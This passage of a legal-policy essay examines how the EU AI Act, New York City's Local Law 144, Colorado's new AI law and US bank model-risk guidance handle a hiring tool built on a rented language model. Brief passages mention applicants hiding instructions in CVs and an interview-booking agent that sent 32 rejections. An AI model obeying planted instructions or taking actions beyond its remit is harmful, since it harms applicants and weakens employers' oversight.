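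Schnurr suggests that how a supplier shares information should depend on how sensitive it is. The supplier can publish a model's purpose and main functions on its website, as long as it states which version of the model this information covers. It can share performance results and test procedures with individual customers under a confidentiality agreement. For the most sensitive material, such as details of data sourcing or security weaknesses, he suggests that the supplier inform an authority or a trusted third party instead of the customer.

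The model company should also send some information without being asked, because Firm B cannot ask about a newly discovered fault it has never heard of. The company should send other information only on request, because it does not know that Firm B is worried about vocational qualifications.

The confidential channel would reassure an inspector more than it would help Firm B. If an auditor confirmed that the model company had checked its data for bias, Firm B still would not know which biases the company had found, so it would not know which tests to run on the ranker. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this channel, since the supplier's duty is to the provider.

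He would also limit the duty to information that the provider needs for a particular obligation. Requests would be easier to justify for components that strongly influence the system's risks, so this limit would rarely restrict Firm B, whose model influences almost everything the ranker does. The duty would also apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. If Firm B rented the model through a cloud company, it would send its questions to the cloud company, which would pass them on to the model company.

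This chain is more practical than a separate agreement with every supplier, especially for agents that call other companies' services while running. An agent might look up an applicant's previous employer in a search engine whose operator knows nothing about the hiring tool. But the wording of Article 25(4) suggests direct agreements between the provider and each supplier, and it creates no duty between suppliers. If the model company ignored the cloud company's questions, Firm B would have to fall back on Article 53, which does not depend on a contract.

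Limiting the duty in this way would help companies that sell models and cloud services. CERRE's corporate members, Microsoft among them, discussed the drafts with regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups. They are not responsible for Schnurr's conclusions, and his point about search engines is sound whoever benefits from it. But it would be reasonable for the Commission to hear from employers and job applicants before adopting his limits.

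### Trade secrets and suppliers that exclude high-risk use

Model companies have legitimate reasons for withholding information. Much of what distinguishes one model from another is how its maker chose and prepared the data, and a document sent to thousands of customers will not stay secret for long. Attackers could exploit a list of known weaknesses. Answering thousands of detailed questionnaires also costs money, and Schnurr warns that too many broad requests could delay answers to legitimate ones. If the duties seem too heavy or uncertain, suppliers may stop serving high-risk fields, including medicine, where good tools could be very beneficial.

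Read literally, the Act protects a vendor's trade secrets when Firm B converts the vendor's chat assistant, but not when Firm B rents the vendor's model. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under "paragraphs 2 and 3". Paragraph 3 involves no sharing of information, while paragraph 4, which does, is missing. This looks like a numbering error, and the Omnibus left paragraph 5 unchanged when it rewrote paragraphs 2 and 4. Recital 88 partly fills the gap by stating that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, but a recital can't change an article's wording.

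In most cases, the two sides can compromise. A one-page summary of how the model did on German CVs would be much more useful to Firm B than details of how the corpus was built, which it does not need. The summary would also reveal few secrets. Compromise is harder when the information Firm B needs is itself secret, as with the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers.

Suppliers may also want to exclude high-risk uses. A clear ban releases a vendor from Article 25(2), but Article 25(4) has no such exception. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk use there too, for example in their terms of service, because duties meant for high-risk systems could otherwise spread to digital services in general. He would not extend this exception to suppliers that knowingly accept high-risk use or advertise their products for it.

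His proposal is fair to a supplier that does not know what its customer is doing, but it is a doubtful reading of the law, because lawmakers rewrote Article 25(4) in 2026 without adding the exception that Article 25(2) already contained. As a result, a supplier can avoid the duty in Article 25(2), which has the more detailed list, by including a sentence in its terms. It cannot clearly avoid the duty in Article 25(4), which leaves the details to negotiation.

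### Open models and the evidence from Hugging Face

Firm B could avoid negotiating by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines. It could then inspect the parameters and keep using the same version indefinitely, but it might have nobody to ask about the training. Developers of free open-source models without systemic risk do not have to give their users the documentation in Annex XII. They are still subject to Article 25(4), because its exception for open-source components excludes general-purpose models. A developer is very unlikely to sign an agreement with every employer that downloads its model. A licence might serve as the written agreement, but a standard licence is unlikely to contain what Firm B needs.

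Firm B would depend mainly on the model card, a text file in which developers describe their model. For the study cited earlier on Article 53 duties, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected more than 4.2 million cards for models, data sets and applications from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. They collected them in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

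Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, contained a relevant mention of the AI Act. Two people classified each of these cards by hand and found that 1,129 (81%) contained statements about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Developers claimed, for example, that they complied or that compliance was up to the user, but few explained how anyone had complied. One developer wrongly treated a computing threshold from the Commission's non-binding guidelines as part of the Act, and concluded that the model was not general-purpose.

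This study counted mentions of the Act, but a card could describe a model's data thoroughly without mentioning any law. Many of the three million models on the platform are also probably too narrow to fall under Chapter V. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that give more direct evidence of documentation quality. One scored 100 model cards against Annex IV and found that technical details were usually present, while most information about safety and interpretability was missing. The other examined 11,682 cards for popular data sets and found that 3.47% described the source of the data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. If Firm B relied on typical cards, it could fill in the architecture but not most of the datasheets.

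Developers can also respond to documentation duties by withdrawing a model. In one discussion the researchers found, the owners of two older versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion said they had retired them partly to prepare for the Act. Firm B should save a copy of whatever documentation it uses, because it has to keep its own file for ten years and a link would be of little use to an inspector if the page had been deleted.

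### Instructions that admit what the provider does not know

Article 13 requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Firm B's readers are its own recruiters, or would be its customers' recruiters if it sold the ranker. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, and the circumstances that could affect its performance.

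Firm B can write most of this honestly without knowing how the model company trained the model, because it concerns the ranker's behaviour. Article 13 is also less demanding than Annex IV about data. When appropriate, the instructions must contain specifications for the input data "or any other relevant information" about the training, validation and testing data. Firm B can describe the CV formats that the ranker accepts and the applications it used for testing. Its instructions might include these points:

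- The ranker is for shop and head-office jobs in Germany, in batches of up to 50 applications.
- It agreed with a panel on 90% of 400 old applications. Only 40 came from people over 55, which is too few to show whether it works as well for them.
- The order of the CVs can affect the ranking, and a second run may give a different shortlist.
- The reasons beside each name are generated text. They may be factually correct without being why the applicant was ranked there.
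- The model company has described the general type and origin of its training data. Firm B does not know whether the data included CVs.

The last point may leave a gap in the instructions, but recruiters can take a known gap into account, and inventing an answer would make the instructions incorrect. Copying the supplier's marketing would also be worse than leaving the gap. If the model company claims that it filtered its data to reduce bias, Firm B should attribute the claim to the company and say that Firm B has not checked it.

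Honest instructions can't solve every problem under Article 13, which also requires a design transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A warning that the written reasons may not be the real ones is correct, but it leaves recruiters without an explanation of the ranking. Firm B might do better to replace the reasons with relevant passages from each CV, which recruiters can check. The passages would not explain the ranking either, but recruiters would be less likely to mistake them for an explanation.

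### Logs on the supplier's servers

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace how the systems worked, spot risks and monitor their operation. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers.

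Firm A runs its software on its own machines, so it controls all the logs. For each applicant, it can store the list of numbers $x$, the score $p$ and the classifier version, and reproduce the decision later.

Firm B's software can record the time, the CVs, the template, the retrieved documents, the settings, the name of the model version and the shortlist. It needs to store the shortlist itself, because sending the same batch again might produce a different one. Other events happen on the model company's servers, and Firm B sees only what comes back. For example, a safety filter might have blocked part of a CV, or the company might have changed the software that processes requests. Schnurr notes that providers who use a supplier's product through a programming interface typically have no access to the logs the supplier generates.

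Suppose an applicant complains four months after a rejection, and the model company deletes its records of requests after 30 days. Firm B can still show an inspector what it sent and received. If the CV reached the model intact and the model ranked it last, those records may be enough. If a filter removed half the CV before it reached the model, Firm B's log would make a technical fault look like a judgement about the applicant.

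Firm B has probably not breached Article 19, because it never controlled the deleted records. Its compliance with Article 12 is less certain, because that article has no exception for events outside the provider's control. An inspector could argue that a system does not allow adequate tracing if the records of relevant events disappear after 30 days. Firm B could reply that Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that a complete record of inputs and outputs is enough for a hiring tool.

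Schnurr suggests that suppliers disclose what they log and share relevant records when a provider suspects a risk. The obvious way for Firm B to arrange this is through the written agreement under Article 25(4). The agreement could require the model company to flag any request that a filter has altered, and to preserve a request's records if Firm B reports a problem within 30 days. Requiring the model company to keep all records for six months would be harder to justify, because thousands of applicants' CVs would stay on its servers for longer than it needs them.

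## When a new prompt or model version requires a new assessment

Firm B's accuracy figures, documentation and instructions describe the ranker as it was at its conformity assessment, so they may no longer be correct if the ranker changes. Article 43(4) therefore requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

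The idea that some changes require a new assessment comes from EU product safety law, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page. The Commission's Blue Guide to that law treats a modified product as new if the change alters its performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. According to Schnurr, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

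These rules assume that a product stays as its maker assessed it until someone deliberately alters it. This is true of a lift, apart from wear, and whoever replaces the motor knows the lift has changed. It is also true of Firm A's classifier, whose weights stay the same until an engineer retrains it. But Firm B's ranker depends on a model that another company can change without anyone at Firm B doing anything or noticing.

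The requirements for high-risk systems apply throughout a system's life, so Firm B can't ignore a harmful change even if it is not a substantial modification. Firm B must carry out a new assessment and sign a new declaration that the ranker complies only if the change is a substantial modification. Whether a change is substantial can also determine who is responsible, because under Article 25(1)(b) anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

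### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after launch. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Suppose Firm A's classifier adjusts its weights every night to fit recruiters' latest decisions. To use the exception, the firm would have to specify beforehand what the classifier may learn from and how much its performance may change.

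Firm B's ranker changes when an employee edits the template or the model company supplies a new model, rather than by learning in this way, so the exception probably does not cover it. But Firm B may not need the exception, since the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned.

It is unclear how specific a plan has to be. If Firm B could just write that "the supplier may update the model", hardly any update would be a substantial modification. If Firm B had to assess the changed system in advance, it could not plan for a model that does not exist yet. A sensible plan would name the kind of change, the tests that must follow it and the results the ranker must achieve. Schnurr similarly expects changes in systems that keep learning to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. He points out that providers can choose strategically how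 broad to make the initial assessment, because a broader one leaves fewer changes that need a new assessment.

### Six changes to Firm B's ranker

The table assumes that Firm B planned for none of these changes.

| Change | Who makes it | Who knows | Affects compliance? | Modifies the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Firm B | Firm B | Depends on the edit | Only if the ranker gets a new job |
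| Refreshed retrieval store | HR staff | HR staff, but perhaps not whoever handles compliance | Possibly | Usually not |
| Changed cut-off | Firm B or a customer | Whoever changes it | Possibly | No |
| New tool | Firm B | Firm B | Very likely | Possibly |
| Announced replacement of the model | Model company, or Firm B when it switches | Both | Likely | No |
| Unannounced change behind the same model name | Model company | Model company | Possibly | No |

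The length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its importance. Correcting a spelling mistake will rarely matter, but adding "prefer applicants with unbroken careers" could put women at a disadvantage and so affect compliance. An edit can also change the system's purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses a tool that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes probably amount to a substantial modification.

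He finds it harder to classify a retailer that only extends the tool to all its advertised jobs, since the tool still serves the same listed use. This extension may be enough to require a new assessment, because Article 3(23) refers to the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed". If Firm B assessed its ranker for shop and head-office jobs, its tests provide little evidence of how well the ranker would choose lorry drivers.

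Adding a job profile to the retrieval store is more like routine maintenance. But in the earlier credit chatbot example, rebuilding the document index more than doubled the rate of false statements, so Firm B should plan for refreshes and run a short test after any large one. Adding a new kind of document, such as attendance records, would be harder to call routine.

Changing a cut-off can matter even when the software stays the same. Suppose Firm B sells a supermarket chain the ranker with an adjustable shortlist length, and the chain reduces the length from ten names to five. Half the people who would have reached a recruiter no longer do, and the accuracy figures in the instructions no longer apply because they describe lists of ten. If Firm B had tested lists of five to fifteen and offered that range, it would have foreseen the change. If the chain found a way to go outside that range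 and set the length to three, the chain might become the provider itself.

New tools are easier to classify. If Firm B lets the model look up applicants on the web, the model may discover their religion or confuse them with other people of the same name, and the original assessment covered neither risk.

#### When the model company makes the change

Model companies commonly offer dated versions of a model, which are meant to stay the same until the company retires them, and a general name that always leads to the latest version. A firm that uses a dated version can choose when to switch, up to the retirement date. Switching replaces all the parameters $\theta$, so the firm's old test results describe a system it no longer runs. The effects can be large, as in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, where most of the later models had the opposite racial bias to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The European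 Commission page gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and a new model is surely a bigger change for a CV ranker.

If Firm B uses the general name, the model company can replace the model without Firm B doing anything. Read literally, Article 25(1)(b) might then make the model company the provider of the ranker, as the third party that made the change. A court would probably reject that reading. The model company updated its own product, may never have heard of the ranker, and could not know which changes Firm B had planned for. It makes more sense to hold Firm B responsible for choosing a name that could later refer to a different model.

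Even a dated version may not be completely fixed, because the model company can change its safety filters or the software that runs the model. Schnurr also describes companies testing updates by randomly sending some users' requests to the new version. Two people applying to Firm B on the same day could then face different models. He considers it uncertain whether such a test is research or already counts as using a modified system. The Act exempts research before launch, except for testing in real-world conditions.

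According to Schnurr, the Act largely doesn't specify how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about modifications. Firm B's written agreement with the model company should therefore require notice of changes and exclude Firm B's requests from such experiments.

Retirement dates also limit the exemption for tools already in use by 2 December 2027, because that exemption ends when a tool's design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, other units of the same "type and model" share the exemption as long as the design remains unchanged. Firm A can avoid such a change, but Firm B will have to switch models if its model company retires the current one in 2029, and that switch is probably a significant change. Firm B could not argue that it had planned the switch in its initial assessment, because an exempt system never had one.

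### A better average with 60 new mistakes

Suppose Firm B extends its test to 1,000 old applications, 200 of them from people over 55. It runs the ranker on them with the current model and then with the new version, and compares each set of decisions with a panel's.

| Applicants | Right with old version | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right with new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 55 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 30 | 10 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
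| 55 or under | 720 of 800 (90%) | 30 | 70 | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| All | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 60 | 80 | 920 of 1,000 (92%) |

The average has improved by two points, but the ranker now reaches a different decision on 140 people, or 14%. Of the 80 mistakes it makes with the new version, 60 concern applicants it used to judge correctly.

McNemar's test, which Firm B used for its name-swap test, shows how strong the evidence of an improvement is:

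$$\chi^2 = \frac{(80-60)^2}{80+60} \approx 2.9$$

If the two versions were equally accurate, a value this high would occur by chance in about nine of every hundred tests. But for applicants over 55, the statistic is $(30-10)^2/40 = 10$, and a value that high would occur by chance in only about two of every thousand tests. Firm B therefore has weak evidence that the new version is better overall and strong evidence that it is worse for older applicants.

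The ranker's compliance could be affected even though its average accuracy rose. The 90% figure for people over 55 in Firm B's documentation is now wrong. Firm B should also check whether the new mistakes are mostly overlooking good older applicants, which may be age discrimination, or mostly shortlisting weak ones, which causes a different harm.

Some of the 140 changes may be ordinary variation between runs. If two runs of the old version differ on 50 of the 1,000 applicants, this variation could explain many of the changes. Firm B has to measure the variation before the old version becomes unavailable.

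The law is less clear about how much has to change. The article requires that compliance "is affected", whereas the recital refers to any change that "may affect" it. On a narrow reading, a new version that still meets every requirement would not be a substantial modification. But Firm B would have to run most of the tests needed for a new assessment to know that the version meets them, so the narrow reading would save it some paperwork but little testing.

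### Schnurr's criteria for deciding

Schnurr proposes that official guidance treat a change as likely to affect compliance if it does any of the following:

- adds functions that create new or greater risks
- significantly changes how well the system does its task
- significantly changes other properties, such as bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret the system

A two-point rise in average accuracy might not meet the second criterion, but the fall in accuracy for older applicants would meet the third. Schnurr would add numerical thresholds where feasible, provided they do not favour particular technologies.

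He also sorts changes by where they occur. Changes to the model include fine-tuning it on different data. Changes to the system include new tools and data sources, as well as revised system prompts that enable new capabilities. Changes to safeguards include replacing a filter, and organisational changes include new arrangements for human oversight. The organisational category is useful but fits awkwardly with Article 3(23). If Firm B stopped asking recruiters to review the ranker's rejections, applicants would face a greater risk, yet one could argue that the AI system itself had not changed.

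Finally, he suggests that the Commission list changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as EU guidance on software in medical devices does. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* (2025) includes guidelines on substantial modification in the Commission's plans, but there is no sign of a draft yet. Until the guidelines appear, companies have to work with a definition that, according to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, "remains vaguely described".

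*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) addresses the related question of when changing a general-purpose model makes a company the provider of a new one. Its proposed test combines a computing threshold with a structured review of whether the change adds or increases risks. The review would suit Firm B's ranker better than the threshold, because editing a prompt uses no training computation. The paper places prompting at the low end of its scale of customisation, which is right as a description of the technical work, but a prompt edit could still change more shortlists than light fine-tuning.

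Schnurr wants to keep routine updates outside the definition of a substantial modification, because a provider that fears a new assessment may leave a known fault unfixed. But small changes can add up. If guidance required no new assessment for accuracy drops of less than two points, Firm B could make six edits that each lowered accuracy for older applicants by 1.5 points, taking it from 90% to 81%. Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification, but he acknowledges the extra burden.

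Firm B could avoid most of this burden by always comparing the ranker with the version it assessed, not the previous version. It needs only the stored test results to do this. Finding the cause of a new kind of fault is harder. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base version of a model, so that someone can rerun it and see whether a harmful output came from the original or from later customisation. A firm that rents a model cannot keep a copy, and loses this option when the supplier retires the version.

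### Risks that arise without a modification

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which better criteria would not answer. They argue that the Act attaches its duties to particular models and systems, as if examining them before release could reveal all the risks. An AI agent's risks also depend on its surroundings, including the tools it can access and the permissions people give it. Those surroundings can change while the agent stays the same.

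If an employer gives the agent that books interviews access to the company's email account, the agent can start sending rejections, even though its model and code haven't changed. It is debatable whether that permission changes the AI system or only how the employer uses it. If applicants start hiding instructions in their CVs, the risk increases even though nobody has modified the system. Even Firm A has a mild form of this problem, because its classifier could become less accurate if different kinds of people started applying.

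Schnurr's hospital example shows how a permitted change to one system can cause trouble in another. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The recalibration is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system, which no one has changed, now receives scores that mean something slightly different, and it may miss patients who are getting worse.

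Gardhouse and colleagues direct this criticism at agents. They accept that the Act's general approach is arguably appropriate for traditional AI and even for generative AI. Firm B's ranker does one job and returns a list, so it is closer to the systems they think the Act can handle. As alternatives, they discuss laws in California and New York that base duties on the developer rather than the model, but those laws cover only large developers, so they would not apply to a company like Firm B.

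### Can planning and monitoring cope?

A defender of the Act could reply that providers can plan for broad kinds of change and then monitor the effects. Article 72 already requires them to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for hiring tools.

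For announced changes, this reply is convincing. Firm B could write in its initial assessment that it may adopt a newer version of the same model if the ranker passes three checks:

- It agrees with the panel on at least 88% of the 1,000 applications.
- Its accuracy for each main age group is no more than three points below the assessed figure.
- The gap in the name-swap test has not grown by more than one point.

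The new version in the example passes the first check but fails the second. Firm B would find the problem before it harmed any older applicants, and would then have to keep the old version, adjust the prompt and test again, or carry out a new assessment.

Unannounced changes are harder to handle, since Firm B does not know when to run its checks. It can't monitor accuracy directly in live use either, because it never learns how good the rejected applicants would have been. It could instead rerun 200 of the old applications every week. The average would be of little help, since a rise or fall of two points is well within the margin of error of about four points. Counting changed decisions works much better. If 5% of decisions normally differ from the baseline run, Firm B should expect about ten changes, with a standard deviation of

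$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 3.1.$$

A new version that changes 14% of decisions would produce about 28 changes, far too many to be ordinary variation, even allowing for some dependence between applicants in the same batch. Firm B would not know what the model company had changed, and it might already have ranked a week's applicants with the new version. But it could stop using the ranker, ask the model company for an explanation and have recruiters review that week's rejections.

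An agent's provider has no equally simple test, because the agent's actions depend on calendars, emails and websites that differ on every run. The provider could record every rejection and have someone check a sample. That would have exposed the 32 rejections by the interview-booking agent, but only if the provider had realised that a scheduling tool might reject people.

Public authorities cannot do this monitoring for providers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies can generally meet their duty to update risk assessments by filing periodic reports, which may miss how an agent behaves between reports. They also report that a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national authority, which would have many other tasks. They would prefer regulators to have ongoing insight into how agents behave in practice, which would require more technical expertise and equipment, and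 different rules.

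## How US rules on hiring, bank models and medical devices meet the same problem

The United States has no general AI law like the AI Act. A city, a state, the bank regulators and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each regulate some of the uses that the Act covers, but the duties they impose apply to different things. Suppose that Firm A and Firm B also hire in New York City and Colorado, so both are subject to the hiring rules there.

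### New York City audits the outcomes

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, which took effect on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

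DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines machine learning and AI by two conditions. The technique must generate a classification or a prediction, such as an assessment of a candidate's fit. A computer must also at least partly identify the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters, to make the classification or prediction more accurate.

An earlier draft had a third condition, quoted by the law blog Byte Back, that limited the definition to techniques whose inputs and parameters someone had refined "through cross-validation or by using training and testing data". Firm A uses cross-validation when it divides its records into five parts and uses each in turn for validation, so the draft came close to defining AI as what Firm A does. DCWP dropped the condition to widen the definition.

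Firm B's ranker clearly meets the first of the remaining conditions. On the second, Firm B could argue that the model company set the parameters to predict text and give better answers, not to predict who would do well in a shop. The argument is weak, because the ranking depends on those same parameters and the computer need only have done part of the work of setting them.

The law also covers only tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. One of DCWP's examples is a list of candidates ordered by how well their cover letters match the job description. Firm B uses its template to request almost exactly this.

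The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If Firm B's recruiters read only the ten CVs on the shortlist, the ranking alone has eliminated the other 40 applicants, and the law applies. If they read all 50 and treat the ranking as one of three equally important factors, the law does not apply. By contrast, the European Commission does not think human review changes a tool's purpose under the AI Act.

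A general-purpose model may also fall outside the rule because it can write prose. A recruiter might ask for a paragraph on each applicant's strengths instead of a ranking. The paragraph could influence her as much as a score would, but it is not clearly a simplified output.

#### The impact ratio

The auditor mainly calculates selection rates and impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the tool moves forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

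Suppose Firm B's ranker has processed 1,000 New York applicants, half of them women, in 20 batches of 50. It shortlisted 110 men and 90 women. The impact ratio for women is

$$\frac{90/500}{110/500} = \frac{18\%}{22\%} \approx 0.82.$$

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city borrowed its method from the 1978 federal guidelines, which generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so 0.82 would be just above that threshold.

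The ratio is unstable for small groups. In DCWP's sample audit, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out a group that, like this one, makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and publish the group's numbers.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. This works for Firm A's classifier, whose probabilities take many different values. But a language model asked for marks out of ten may give many applicants the same mark. If 20 of 100 applicants get an eight, 60 get a seven and 20 get a five, the median is seven and only the 20 with an eight score above it. If men and women were equally likely to get an eight, the ratio would not show a disparity even if everyone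 with a five were a woman.

The audit requires nothing from the model company and does not involve the pre-training corpus. Unlike a matched-pair test, it compares real applicants with different CVs, so it could detect the harm done by a ranker that undervalues vocational qualifications. However, it cannot distinguish that harm from a real difference in the groups' qualifications. It also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good candidates, so a program that picked ten names at random from each batch would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample.

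#### Which data a new prompt can use

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning data from a tool's use on real candidates. All other data is test data. Firm A's 20,000 old applications are test data because the classifier did not assess those people when they applied. An employer may use test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The published summary must then explain why the audit used test data and how the auditor obtained it. An employer that has never used the tool may instead rely on other employers' historical data.

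These options assume it is clear what "the tool" is. If the tool is the model plus Firm B's template, a new template may be a new tool with no history, and Firm B would start again with test data. If the tool is a vendor's chat assistant, Firm B could start by relying on results from employers who used the same assistant with quite different prompts. Firm B could learn very little about its own ratios from theirs.

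The annual deadline causes a similar problem, because the rules don't require an early audit when a tool changes. Firm B could complete an audit in January, rewrite its template in February and publish the January figures until the following year. The rules on data could also tie the next audit to an old version. DCWP gives the example of an employer with three years of statistically significant data, which may not use an audit based on test data. If Firm B had that much data and then replaced both its template and its model, and the result was still the same tool, it would have to base its next audit on rankings from the version it no longer uses, not a test of the new one.

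### Colorado asks what the developer knows

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old act was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027, so neither law is in force in December 2026. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the start further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

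The two laws treat training data very differently. The 2024 act would have required the developer of a high-risk system to give its customers a high-level summary of the types of training data, and to document how it governed the data sets and checked their sources for suitability and possible bias. Firm A could have written all this from its own records, but a company selling a tool like Firm B's would have had the same trouble as under Article 10 of the AI Act.

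The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires only a description of the categories of data used to train the tool, "to the extent known". A seller of Firm B's ranker could write that the model company trained on web pages, books and code, and that it does not know whether these included CVs. This spares the seller an impossible task but also removes its reason to ask the model company for more detail. A seller that questioned its supplier could have to disclose more than a competitor that did not. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the other duties that the legislature dropped.

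The new law's definitions fit prompted models better because they no longer depend on how a tool was built. The law covers technology that processes personal data and produces rankings, scores, recommendations or other information for decisions about people, if the output materially influences an important decision such as hiring. It lists ranking candidates as one kind of influence.

The law exempts a chat assistant if its acceptable use policy forbids using it for such decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for them. Firm B's template configures the assistant for hiring, so the exemption would no longer apply. As under the AI Act, writing a prompt can bring a general tool under the rules without changing its parameters.

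Firm B would still not have a developer's duties, because the law exempts companies that build a tool only for internal use. It would be a deployer, like any other employer that uses such a tool. If it sold the ranker to a supermarket chain, it would become a developer. The model company would also be a developer if it marketed its model as a component for hiring tools, but not if Firm B used the model without the model company's knowledge.

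Developers must also notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. These include changes to model parameters or default settings that the developer should know are likely to affect the tool's performance in its intended use. If Firm B sold the ranker, it would have to tell the chain about a new model version, and probably about a significant prompt edit. But the model company would not have to notify Firm B unless someone had marketed, licensed or configured its product to influence such decisions, so Firm B might not learn of a model change it should report. The AI Act, as Schnurr observed, largely leaves update notices to the companies involved.

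The human review requirement is still written for a model like Firm A's. A rejected applicant can ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. At Firm A, these are the details with the largest effect on the applicant's score, which an engineer can calculate from the weights. Firm B cannot rely on its model's stated reasons to identify the factors. It could estimate them by removing one detail at a time from the CV and running the batch again, but each request would then take many runs.

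The state attorney general, who alone can enforce these duties, must adopt rules on the applicant's rights by 1 January. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He objects that the rules were still in draft in October and that businesses have only a promise that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The request is self-interested, but a promise of restraint does not bind the attorney general later.

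### Bank regulators leave generative AI out

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance to banks on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance, as quoted by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates".

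A credit classifier like Firm A's fits this definition because it uses details such as income and debts to estimate the probability that a borrower will default. The guidance expected a bank to check such a model in two main ways.

The bank had to assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data made sense for the job. For the classifier, that included explaining why each piece of information about a borrower should help to predict default. The bank also had to compare the model's outputs with what happened. If the classifier gives 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default each, about 30 should default, and 60 defaults would be a clear warning. Under the guidance, the same principles applied to purchased models, and vendors were expected to provide evidence of how they had developed and tested them.

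Suppose a bank prompts a general-purpose model to read a loan application and write a recommendation. A written recommendation is not a quantitative estimate, so the bank could argue that the 2011 guidance did not cover it. If the prompt also asks for a probability of default, the output looks quantitative. The bank could compare those probabilities with later defaults, but conceptual soundness would be much harder to show, because the bank would have to explain, without seeing the training data, why a model trained mainly to predict text should be good at estimating default.

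The regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still defines models in terms of quantitative estimates, but limits the definition to "complex" methods, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules. It is also more flexible about conceptual soundness, noting that for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than examining its theory.

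The passage on vendors would also suit a prompted model. Under it, a bank that doesn't receive the vendor's code, data or methodology should still try to understand the model's design and development data, monitor its results, and document any changes the bank makes to fit the model to its own business.

A footnote then excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". So the regulators relaxed the requirement that would have been hardest for prompted models to meet, while also removing those models from the guidance. The exclusion depends on the technology rather than the task, so a generative model asked to estimate a borrower's chance of default is excluded even though a classifier that makes the same estimate is covered. The boundary is also unclear for systems that combine the two. If a bank used a language model to turn applications into lists of numbers and fed these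 to an ordinary statistical classifier, the classifier would be covered, but the language model might not be.

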